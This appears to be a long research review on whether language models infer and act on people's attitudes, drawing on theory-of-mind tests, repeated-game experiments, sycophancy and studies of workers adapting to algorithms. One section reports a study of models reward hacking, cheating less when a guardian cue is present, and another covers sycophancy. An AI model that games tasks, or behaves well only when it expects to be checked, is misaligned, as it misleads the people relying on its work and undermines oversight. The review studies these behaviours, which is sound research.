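GPT-5's near-perfect result on the container task might partly reflect training on similar tasks. Versions of the false-belief task have appeared in textbooks and papers for forty years, and models learn from such texts. To guard against this, Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write his stories in August 2021, and he used models whose training data ended before September 2021. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did no worse on their new items than on the published ones. Later models may have trained on the materials of both studies, which are public. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of variations because a model could train on it and pass without showing what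 it had learned. But familiarity doesn't guarantee success. GPT-5 missed more than a third of the behaviour questions in SimpleToM, whose first version came out in 2024.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they have not settled whether a model must only give the same answers as people or must also reach them by the same kind of computation. Kosinski had proposed that either the models that pass the tests have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman replied in 2023 that we may accept the tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because we judge minds partly by what we know of how they work. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, similarly argue that people and models may make identical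 choices through different processes.

Whether a system reasons about people's minds or matches patterns in their prose matters less to a courier than to a psychologist. If it reliably picks out the couriers who resent the firm, it can treat them worse either way. The process still affects where the system goes wrong. GPT-3.5 could handle a bag with a false label but not one that Sam had labelled herself, and a system that relied on similar shortcuts might work well on ordinary messages and fail on unusual ones. It might, for example, mistake a courier who writes curtly because English is her third language for a resentful one.

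The stories also make the task easier than it would be at work. Sohail and colleagues point out that a respondent to a story is a third-party observer. The narrator supplies the facts, such as that Sam did not look inside, and no character tries to mislead the reader. Couriers who fear a penalty have good reason to hide their feelings, and a system that reads "Fine, thanks for letting me know" must decide whether the courier is content, indifferent or furious. Strachan and colleagues add that the false-belief task is hard for people because they must set aside their own view of the world. A program with no such view may do well on it for reasons that don't carry over to a conversation.

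Most of these tests also ask about beliefs, usually about where something is or what is inside it, whereas a firm looking for disloyal staff would want to know what they feel or want. The tests of irony, hints and faux pas come closer to this, and GPT-4's results on them suggest that by 2023 the best models could often recognise hurt feelings and unspoken wishes in a short written story. Small models do much worse when asked directly about attitude. Saxena and colleagues' figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered fewer than half of OpenToM's questions about a character's attitude. A firm that used a cheap model of this size to read its couriers' messages would probably misjudge many of them.

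## Experiments on whether models act on what they infer about people

In story-based tests, a model never deals with the characters, so these tests can't show whether a model that notices a courier's resentment would treat her any differently. To test that, researchers need a setting in which the model's choices can leave someone worse off. Most have used games in which a model plays many rounds for points against the same partner. A smaller number of studies vary how a user addresses the model and compare its responses.

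### Predicting a partner and playing against one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. People normally do both, so a driver who expects the car ahead to brake will slow down. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume the same of a language model, which may predict a partner's next move correctly but choose its own move as if it had made no prediction.

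Riemer and colleagues tested this by having models play rock, paper, scissors against a simple program that made the same move in all 100 rounds. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the program always plays rock, a player who notices can play paper and average nearly 1 point a round, while a player who picks moves at random averages 0. The researchers measured regret, which is how many fewer points a player averages per round than the best possible play would earn, so random play has a regret of 1. They also asked each model to predict the program's moves, and calculated the regret it would have had by always playing the best reply to its own predictions.

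| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost every move its opponent made in rock-paper-scissors and still played little better than chance. Game theory recommends playing the three moves equally often against an expert stranger, because no opponent can exploit that strategy. But the strategy misses an easy win against a partner who has played rock forty times in a row.

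The counting program is very simple, but it responded to its partner's behavior far better than Llama 2 or Mixtral did. It records how often the partner makes each move, tries its own options and settles on the ones that score well. It has no representation of what the partner wants or believes. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by how well a player adapts and do not require any model of a mind.

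When the researchers told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make, the model's regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238. That was still nearly three times the regret of the counting program, which did not have this information. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble reasoning over a long record of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did better when given only the payoffs or only the record than when given both.

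DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, a reasoning model, had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly against a partner that always made the same move, but predicted only 64 percent of that partner's moves. Its results against a partner that copied its previous move were erratic. It did much better than the counting program in one game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it lost about 4.8 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the program, despite predicting 89 percent of the partner's moves.

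The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this mismatch the knowing-doing gap. If an auditor asks a model that assigns shifts to assess a courier, even a fair and accurate answer reveals little about the shifts the courier will get. The auditor would have to compare the shifts themselves.

Riemer and colleagues want developers to build systems that adapt better, because an assistant should treat a beginner differently from an expert. But they expect people to feel differently about a machine whose interests conflict with their own, and they support guardrails in that case. A courier's interests overlap with the goals of the firm's software in some ways, such as getting the parcels delivered, but conflict over who works on Saturday night.

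### How a model answers a single defection

The prisoner's dilemma is a game about whether to trust a partner. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 8 points each | Model 0, partner 10 |
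| Model defects | Model 10, partner 0 | 5 points each |

The model earns more in any one round by defecting, whatever its partner does. But if both defect, they get 5 points each instead of the 8 they would get by cooperating. Over several rounds, a player can also reward or punish its partner for earlier choices, so the game is a convenient test of whether a model responds to its partner's behavior.

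Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the game. The program scored 10 points, but would have scored 82 if GPT-4 had kept cooperating. The researchers reworded the instructions, relabelled the options and changed points into dollars or coins, but the two players still hardly ever cooperated, except in two of the versions with coins.

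Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving. But self-interest would also explain its moves, because it earned 90 points by defecting against a partner who kept cooperating, and would have earned 72 by cooperating again. GPT-4 defected in every round when the researchers told it beforehand that the partner would defect only once.

Another variation is harder to explain by self-interest. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again, from the third round according to the preprint of the same work (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). The payoffs and the partner's moves were the same, but GPT-4 now had a reason to read the defection as an accident. This is as close as these games come to a response to attitude, since how GPT-4 treated its partner depended on why the partner had supposedly defected. But the experimenters supplied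 the reason, and GPT-4 didn't work it out from the partner's behaviour.

The same study found that GPT-4 failed to act on its predictions in a game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players score only if they choose the same option but prefer different ones. GPT-4 got 10 points when both chose its favourite and 7 when both chose its partner's. The partner alternated between the two options. GPT-4 could predict this pattern from the fifth round, but it kept choosing its own favourite, so it scored in only half of the rounds and averaged 5 points per round. Alternating with its partner would have earned it an average of 8.5.

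The model started taking turns when the researchers made it predict its partner's move before choosing its own. They then tested the versions with and without this prediction step on 195 people, each of whom played ten rounds of both games. In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher against the version that predicted first, with a standardised effect of 0.74, and matched its choices more often. Their scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not differ significantly. The Battle of the Sexes result shows that a model's responsiveness to people can benefit them as well as threaten them.

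GPT-4 was the strongest model in that study, and other models of its generation behaved differently. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and were slow to retaliate against partners who defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 exploited its partner unless the partner always cooperated.

### Newer models and their habits

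*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 38 games. For cooperation games, it reports the probability that a model cooperates in the next round after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. The difference between these probabilities shows how much the model's choice depends on its partner's last move.

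| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does, so a person gains nothing by being nice to it, just as the courier gains nothing by being nice to software that assigns shifts at random. Llama 3.3 70B rewards defection slightly, which no standard strategy does. The models at the top of the table respond strongly to their partner's conduct.

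Even those models seem to follow a rule they would apply to any partner. The rule is close to tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In Pettit's terms, these models are closer to plan-takers like the lifeguards than to plan-makers like the council. Such a plan is easy to learn and live with, because anyone can see what brings on a penalty and how to end it.

Affonso also classes Claude models as reciprocators and Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, because the Gemini 3 models cooperate after a defection less than 3 percent of the time. This measure can't separate the two types, since a perfect tit-for-tat player never cooperates straight after a defection either. The types differ in what they do once the partner starts cooperating again, which a figure based only on the previous round doesn't show. The strongest models also played each combination of game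 and opponent only once, and the trials Affonso reports for the two halves of the design add up to about 57,900, against a stated total of 51,906. The large differences, such as the one between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, probably don't depend on these problems, but the small ones might.

The last round of the game shows how a model behaves when its partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in round one and more than half the time up to round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in round ten. A player like Gemini 3 Pro treats its partner well as long as the partner can punish it. The courier can never punish the software that allots her shifts, so the way it treats equals may be weak evidence of how it would treat her.

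Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran a laboratory experiment with 234 people. In three of the four treatments, participants played seven prisoner's dilemma games against GPT-5.2, with an 80 percent chance after each round that the game would continue. In the fourth, people played each other. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points, and mutual defection earned each 17.

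GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Tit-for-tat described its play best in every treatment, but once a person had defected, GPT-5.2 kept punishing them for longer than people do. Each round of punishment left the person at least 13 points worse off than cooperation would have, so the model was clearly treating them worse, not just changing its wording. It was responding to something the person did, though, and most people would find the punishment fair, if a little harsh.

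### Recognising a particular partner

A model can play tit-for-tat without inferring anything about who its partner is, but to adapt to a particular partner it has to make such inferences and then act on them. Two studies from late 2026 examined these steps separately.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 games of 30 rounds each against five kinds of program. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat, and one cooperated until the model defected and then defected for good. The model was not told the name of the game or which program it faced, and it saw only the last ten rounds. They stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and measured two of its probabilities, one for which opponent it was playing and one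 for whether it would defect.

The model's view of the opponent usually formed before its decision, and changes in that view predicted later changes in the decision better than changes in the decision predicted later changes in the view. This held for all five opponents. Deleting individual sentences from the reasoning also changed the model's later output, which suggests that the reasoning affected what the model did. Das and Dube also find signs of ideas such as fear of exploitation in the model's internal activations even when its written reasoning omits them.

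The model easily identified opponents that always made the same move. In one game against the program that always cooperated, it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining 23. Game theory recommends this, and a model given a table of payoffs has little reason to do otherwise. Still, the result suggests that being agreeable may not keep a person safe. In the courier model, staying silent lowers the chance of a penalty, but here the partner that never objected did badly because the model had correctly recognised that it never would.

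The model was much worse at identifying tit-for-tat, getting it wrong in almost half of the rounds. In a typical failure, both sides defected for a while, and the model then concluded that its partner always defects and kept defecting. But the partner was only copying the model's moves, and would have gone back to cooperating as soon as the model did. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where it misidentified tit-for-tat, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. Its confidence also rose as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

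A manager can make the same mistake for years with an employee who has become curt because he was curt with her first. A firm using a model with this flaw might record a courier as hostile when she was only responding to bad shifts, and then give her more of them.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a stronger model and a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same place, and otherwise the hider wins one. Some of the opponents were programs that keep a numerical estimate of what the model will do next and update it after each round. The researchers knew these opponents' exact estimates, so they could compare them with the model's report.

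When told correctly what its opponent expected, GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 96.3 percent of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7 percent when it wasn't told. It had much more trouble working out the expectation from the record of play. Its reports were less accurate than a constant guess, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. Asking it to state the opponent's expectation before predicting the next move did not reliably improve the prediction.

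In Riemer's experiments, Llama 3 could not make full use of the partner's next move even when the researchers told it what the move would be. In Xie's, GPT-5.4 made good use of the information it was given but was poor at finding it out for itself. The games differ and Xie's samples are small, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that newer models now struggle mainly to infer things from a partner's conduct. It also fits the result in SimpleToM, where models predicted behaviour far better after being reminded what the character knew.

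Smaller studies and tests of other games also found that adaptation lags behind. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared six models with people on rock, paper, scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and found that reasoning models did well when the best move was obvious but struggled to infer and adapt to an opponent's strategy. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, 99.1 percent of Astra's measured decisions in games played for chips were as good as perfect play. Perfect play here means a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and it is the same whoever the opponent is. *GENSTRAT* concludes that reasoning about the opponent does not yet help in these games, and adds that single deals without memory give a model little chance to adapt. A very capable model may thus beat a person without noticing them.

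### Rude, critical and generous users

The players in these games affect each other only through their moves. People who use a chatbot also have a tone of voice, and many suspect that it affects how the chatbot responds.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, each written in five versions from very polite to very rude, for 250 prompts in all. The model answered 80.8 percent correctly when the questions were very polite and 84.8 percent when they were very rude, a difference of two questions in fifty in the rude user's favor. Earlier studies had linked rudeness to worse answers, and Dobariya and Kumar suggest that newer models may react differently. Because the study used one model and so few questions, the safest conclusion is that tone had a small effect and that its direction is unreliable.

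The tone of a prompt also affects the length of the reply. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that prompts without polite wording led to replies more than 14 tokens longer, a token being a word or a piece of one. For customers who pay by the token, this added $0.000168 per prompt, or about a dollar for every 6,000 prompts. Longer replies are not better or worse in themselves, so this is a change in wording with an incidental cost, which is far too small to make customers more polite.

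Criticism had a larger effect in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which uses ideas from criminology to study reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it. Three models cheated this way: GPT-5.6, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. Their combined rate was 68 percent of episodes under ordinary conditions and 86 percent after repeated failure and criticism. A threat to shut the model down left the rate almost unchanged, at 67 percent.

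Cheating leaves people who rely on the work worse off, but this difference of 18 percentage points doesn't show that the model penalises people for criticising it. The condition combined criticism with repeated failure, and a model that keeps failing at a task has more reason to cheat whatever anyone has said to it. The researchers also ran this comparison after seeing their planned results and did not correct for the number of tests they tried. An experiment would need to vary the criticism alone to show that the model cheats more because someone criticised it.

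The same study tested a cue suggesting what criminologists call a guardian, someone whose presence discourages an offence. The cue reduced GPT-5.6's cheating from 97 to 75 percent of episodes and left the other two models' rates about the same. If this effect is real, it resembles anticipation in the opposite direction, because the model adjusts its behaviour to someone who might be able to check on it.

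Offers of reward are harder to test because nobody can actually pay a language model, and a model might work harder when offered money only because the people in its training data do. *Artificial Effort* (2026) therefore independently varies whether the prompt offers pay for each correct answer and whether it asks the model to behave like a human. A response to the offer without the request to act human would be more interesting here. If a system with power treated people better in return for promised money, it could be bribed, and people with something to offer would have a reason to seek its favor.

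None of these experiments gives the model control over anything the user needs. A wrong quiz answer is a minor inconvenience, and the user can ask again in another tone. The studies show that a user's tone can affect a model's output, but not how a model that sets someone's wages would respond to a rude message from them.

### When the assistant does the flattering

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it shifts its answers towards what the user seems to want. They usually test for this by asking a question twice, once neutrally and once after stating an opinion, and counting how often the answer moves towards the opinion. In another test, they object to a correct answer without giving a reason and count how often the model backs down. A likely cause is that developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to give better ratings to replies that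 agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering.

Sycophancy is evidence of two of the four abilities behind strategic responsiveness. To be sycophantic, a model must infer the user's view from what they write and change its answer in response. Unlike the politeness effects, sycophancy can change the substance of a reply as well as its style. A person who asks whether to stop taking a medicine may get worse advice if they mention that they want to stop.

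Here, though, the roles in the republican stories are reversed: the assistant behaves like the senators under Tiberius, and the user is in the position of the emperor. Agreeing with everyone is a different disposition from punishing those who disagree, so we can't infer that such a model would demand flattery if it had power over people. A sycophantic system might even be comfortable to complain to. If the courier could tell it directly that she deserved better shifts, and it tended to give way, complaining would lower her chance of a bad month (s would be smaller than q), and silence would cost her money. Her quieter colleagues would probably end up with the shifts she avoided.

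That would still leave the courier with a reason to tailor what she says, because her words could influence the system. Like Pettit's door-keeper, it would respond to flattery, and people would learn which phrases worked. They would also do better the more confidently they wrote, which would favour those who are used to getting their way.

In most workplaces, however, the user would be the manager, not the courier. He would write the instructions and read the results, so a sycophantic model would tend to agree with him. Suppose he asks it to review the courier's messages and adds that he has always found her difficult. A model that leans towards his opinion will rate her messages as more hostile than it otherwise would, and its review will repeat his prejudice in what looks like an independent assessment. She would then have reason to be careful around the manager, because his opinion would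 count both directly and through the model's review, but flattering the software would not help her.

The game experiments give some support to this worry, though they do not measure sycophancy. GPT-4 treated the same partner more kindly after one sentence saying the partner could make mistakes, and GPT-5.4 used information about its opponent well as long as someone else provided it. If models rely so readily on what they are told about a person, whoever tells them has a lot of influence over how they treat that person.

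### Who is writing, and what the system remembers

A message can reveal its writer's traits as well as their opinions. Spelling, vocabulary and the places someone mentions may suggest their age, schooling or first language, and a model trained on enormous amounts of text has learned how such signs go together. Inferences about traits and inferences about attitudes give people different reasons to adapt. Praise was no use against the Dutch benefits system, but people who expect a model to guess a trait from their writing can disguise the writing. The courier whose third language is English might hide her background by running her messages through a program that makes them sound native, whereas her colleague deletes a complaint to hide an opinion.

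Such guesses are easiest to check when researchers know the truth, as Das and Dube did because they had chosen the program their model was playing. The model was good at recognising partners with one simple habit but poor at recognising partners that reacted to what the model did. Couriers' messages are full of reactions to late payments and to the firm's earlier messages, so a model that accurately infers couriers' fixed traits might still misjudge their attitudes towards the firm.

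Stored memory determines how long an inference can matter. A language model doesn't retain anything between conversations on its own, so developers who want continuity have to save notes or transcripts and give them to the model later. Without that record, a remark can influence only the conversation it was made in, and in the courier model, last month's complaint would add nothing to this month's s. If the firm did keep a record, a single sentence could count against the courier for as long as the file existed, and a later, more capable model could infer something from it that the earlier model had missed.

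*No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a study of politeness across several languages and models, tests whether a polite or impolite exchange affects how a model with memory responds later. The researchers had noticed that their own impolite prompts seemed to get vaguer replies, which made them ruder in turn. An effect that carried over to later exchanges would be more serious than a one-off effect of tone, because the user could no longer undo it by rephrasing the question.

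Giving a model more memory does not always improve its predictions or its play. Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.4 keep its own notes on an opponent, and the notes did not consistently improve its predictions. Llama 3 played the prisoner's dilemma worse when it had the full record as well as the payoffs. Too little memory also causes errors. Das and Dube's model saw only the last ten rounds, so after ten rounds of mutual defection it could not distinguish a tit-for-tat partner from one that always defects, because it no longer saw the earlier rounds in which the partner had cooperated.

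A system's short memory can therefore both help and hurt a person under its power. Old complaints drop out of the record, but what provoked the person may drop out too, while her reply stays. A courier who sent one angry message after three months of polite ones would want the system to keep either the whole history or none of it, and she would not normally get to choose.

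## Studies of people who adapt to algorithms

People may start to watch what they say to a system long before anyone has established that it could use their words against them. Most of the evidence on how they adapt comes from freelance platforms, where software turns clients' feedback into a score that helps decide who gets work, and from experiments in which researchers tell people that an AI will judge them. Neither setting quite matches the courier's, because a freelancer can look for clients elsewhere and people in an online experiment risk losing little more than a small bonus.

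### Freelancers and their scores

Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, describe a large freelancing platform they call GigStars. When a job ends, the client can give the freelancer up to five public stars and a private rating out of ten, which the freelancer never sees. Software combines these ratings into a percentage that appears beside the freelancer's name when clients search. GigStars tells freelancers that contracts left open for a long time and jobs without feedback lower the score, but not by how much.

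The researchers interviewed 66 freelancers between 2017 and 2019, mostly software developers and designers. Many remembered the beginning as hardest, because clients rarely hire anyone who has no reviews. They cut their prices, and some developers took on translation or transcription to collect ratings quickly. One translator almost gave work away in return for five-star reviews, and some clients asked for a discount in exchange for a good review. One designer advised lowering the price, doing a nice job and not complaining, so that the client wouldn't get upset.

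Sometimes they were only obeying a known rule. One designer closed a contract with a client who had stopped replying, because the contract had pulled his score down from 96 to 94. A virtual assistant, afraid of losing her place on the platform, reported a client who wanted to deal with her outside it. Like drivers who slow down for a speed camera, both could protect themselves by doing one particular thing, without having to please anyone.

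At other times they were guessing. A developer helped a friend reword her job title, and the next day the friend rose from fifth place to third in a search. They credited the new title, although a ranking can change in a day for many reasons. Another designer asked dissatisfied clients to leave no feedback, because he had noticed that unrated jobs didn't seem to count towards his average. If GigStars describes its system correctly, many unrated jobs would lower his score too.

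The low prices and unspoken complaints come closer to ingratiation, but they are aimed at the client, because the software only processes ratings and work records and can't be won over. A client who resents a freelancer for refusing a fourth revision may privately give her a low rating, which the software then uses in every later search. A system that cannot detect attitudes can therefore penalize people for having the wrong one, provided that the people who supply its ratings can detect it. Cameron and Rahman (2022) point out in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* that hospitals, hotels and restaurants also use customers to monitor workers whom managers can't observe directly.

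Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2021) found similar habits among freelancers on the platform Upwork. According to Bellesia and colleagues' summary, the freelancers avoided language that could get them suspended, contacted fewer clients and undervalued their own work. They also provided additional services and managed their feelings in front of clients to get good ratings. The trade site Creativepool describes an unnamed study, which seems to be this one, as an analysis of more than 12,000 comments by freelancers. Bucher and colleagues call these habits anticipatory compliance, which is close to what this report calls anticipation. People who know which words the platform forbids can simply obey the rule, but others have to guess, and a cautious person will avoid many harmless words as well.

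Interviews and comments show only what people say they do, and the GigStars sample probably overrepresents people who coped. Fifty of the 66 had scores above 90 percent, and on average they had spent three years on the platform. People who found the flattery unbearable may have left before the interviews. Freelancers also had reasons to humour clients before scores existed, since they wanted repeat business. Neither study has a comparison group to show how much the software added.

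### Ratings that nobody can work out

*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) studies a platform that deliberately made its ratings hard to understand. Rahman spent more than three years interviewing freelancers, studying archives and observing the platform as a registered user. His summary for a general audience, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology, 2021), explains that the platform did this because the old system was easy to game and nearly everyone had close to five stars, so the ratings no longer helped clients choose.

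After the change, some freelancers' ratings rose when a project ended, while others' fell although they had noticed nothing wrong. Even the highest-rated freelancers couldn't work out the criteria, and the platform gave them no way to appeal or find out more.

Freelancers' reactions depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had dropped. Some experimented with ways to raise their ratings, and others cut back their activity. Those who relied on the platform and whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately, which could get them suspended. Freelancers who didn't rely on it looked for work elsewhere, though no other platform offered the same access to clients.

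These freelancers' situation fell somewhere between the two versions of the courier's software. The system responded to what happened on their projects, but they couldn't tell how, so it looked partly random to them. Cutting back makes sense because every finished project could lower a good score, and a freelancer who can't learn which behaviour is safe can at least take that risk less often. People can evidently rearrange their working lives to suit a system without praising it or keeping quiet in front of it.

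### Applicants who believe that an AI is judging them

Freelancers have months or years to develop ideas about how the software they work under operates, but most job applicants can only guess. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company had not mentioned whether a human or an algorithm was assessing them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the average guess was 4.69. People who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in reported adjustment.

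Goergen and colleagues also ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In most, the researchers told some people that an AI would assess them and others that a person would, then compared how the two groups described themselves. People presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a person. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they would approach a task. The average rating was 6.00 out of 7 for an AI assessor and 5.59 for a human one, a gap of 0.44 standard deviations.

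The effect was smaller in a field test on Upwork, where 278 freelancers applied for one of two identical event-planning jobs. On a scale from strongly intuitive to strongly analytical, those who expected an AI to assess them rated themselves 4.41, and those who expected a human rated themselves 4.02. The assignment of freelancers to the two jobs may not have been random. The question also asked applicants to describe themselves in a way that would convince the assessor, which encourages some tailoring.

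In another study, people who described themselves without any mention of assessment averaged 5.42 for analytical approach, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. Participants therefore exaggerated for a human too, but more than twice as much for an AI. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would be accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

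Answers to an imaginary college had no consequences, so Goergen and colleagues also ran a study in which people's answers decided whether they could join a research pool. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Adding the ranks of the four analytical traits gives a score from 10 (all four ranked at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom), with 18 for an even mix. The median score was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for people who expected a person.

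Participants knew whether an algorithm or a person was judging them, but not what the judge valued. Goergen and colleagues trace the difference to a common belief that AI gives most weight to analysis. To test this, they asked some participants to write down a reason why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. The median under an algorithm was 21 for these participants and 19 for those who weren't asked, compared with 20 under a person. Those who were asked therefore presented themselves as more intuitive than people facing a human judge. Changing their belief about the judge changed how they presented themselves, although the judge was the same. The courier similarly changes her conduct when she mistakes random software for software that punishes complaints.

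Of these results, this one comes closest to showing how people behave when they think a machine responds to attitude, because participants displayed more of what they now thought it could appreciate. But the request was a strong hint, so some of them may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

These applicants tried to win favour by guessing what the algorithm rewarded. They didn't praise it, and they had little reason to fear it, since a place in a research pool is worth far less than a job. In an exploratory analysis, people facing an AI did something more like holding back: they played down their creativity, their willingness to take risks, their effort and their attention to ethical and social questions. An applicant who leaves out her ethical concerns because she thinks a machine has no use for them is withholding something, but not because she fears a penalty. Laws such as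 New York City's Local Law 144 require organisations to disclose AI assessment, so more applicants will know that they face an AI and will have to guess what it rewards.

### Workers who know the judge and the criteria

In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half of the workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a human graduate would. Everyone knew the captions would be judged on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were, and a caption in the top 30 percent for its picture earned a dollar. The researchers sent ChatGPT each caption as a separate request without conversation history, so it could respond to the caption but could not build up an assessment of the person who wrote it.

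Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than workers with a human judge (251 characters on average against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted text into 20.1 percent of their captions, compared with 10.4 percent for workers with a human judge. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, for instance from a chatbot.

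They also conclude that the captions written for ChatGPT were worse, but this depends on comparing captions of the same length, and workers wrote captions of different lengths for the two judges. Without adjusting for length, ChatGPT gave higher marks to captions written for a human, 6.32 against 6.05 out of 9, while human graders slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT, 5.07 to 4.97. The difference in pasting is easier to interpret because the software recorded it directly.

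No rule forbade pasting, but people did it half as often for a human judge as for ChatGPT, perhaps because they expected a human to disapprove. They also reported that a high score would make them happier if it came from a human (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). These workers seem to have cared less about how the machine would judge them. This suggests that when a judge has no memory or feelings and people know its criteria, they may have less reason to anticipate its reactions than a human judge's. But the workers had nothing to complain about and no continuing relationship with the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also have criticised an employer more freely in front of ChatGPT.

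### Reading less under suspected surveillance

These experiments lack the threat of punishment that is central to research on government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about how the US National Security Agency collected internet data. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined the effect on Wikipedia readers by tracking monthly views of 48 terrorism-related articles over 32 months, from before the revelations to more than a year after them.

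Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after, then checks whether the level or slope changed. Views dropped after June 2013, and their rising trend turned downwards. He concluded that fear of surveillance had deterred people from reading about lawful but sensitive subjects.

The usual criticism of this design is that something else that happened around the same time could have caused the change. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles on terrorism, and their interest would have faded anyway. Penney also tracked articles on other subjects, which helps to rule out a general loss of readers but not a loss of interest in terrorism. It is also impossible to tell from page counts who stopped reading or why.

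The agency might have been able to connect a reader with an article, but readers had no evidence that it treated anyone worse for looking one up. They knew only that somebody might be watching, as prisoners around an empty watchtower do. If Penney is right, that was enough to deter some of them. His finding also fits the model's result that suspicion suppresses small acts most easily, since a curious reader loses little by skipping an encyclopedia article.

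### The software or the company behind it

The table compares what each system could respond to with what people knew about it.

| Study | What the system could respond to | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellesia and colleagues | Work records and clients' ratings, which could reflect attitude | Part of the rule | Cut prices, complained less, asked clients for feedback or for none |
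| Rahman | Events on their projects, by secret criteria | That ratings moved, but not why | Experimented, worked less, took clients off the platform |
| Goergen and colleagues | In the hypothetical studies, nothing; in others, people's self-descriptions | That an AI was judging them | Presented themselves as more analytical |
| Almog and colleagues | Each caption, separately | The judge and the criteria | Wrote more, pasted more |
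| Penney | Possibly what people read | That surveillance existed | Read fewer sensitive articles |

No system in the table was shown to respond to attitude alone. Attitude mattered only on the freelance platforms, where human clients noticed it.

In each case, people may have been reacting to the organisation rather than the algorithm. Freelancers on GigStars often talked as if they were. One designer said she had become more aware of what "they" were looking for, meaning the company, and another couldn't see how "they" had arrived at her percentage. Bellesia and colleagues also mention research by Möhlmann and colleagues (2021) in which some gig workers expressed gratitude and loyalty towards their platform. These workers may have been sincere, but if they also hoped to gain something, they must have had the company's staff in mind, since a program that averages ratings takes no account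 of gratitude.

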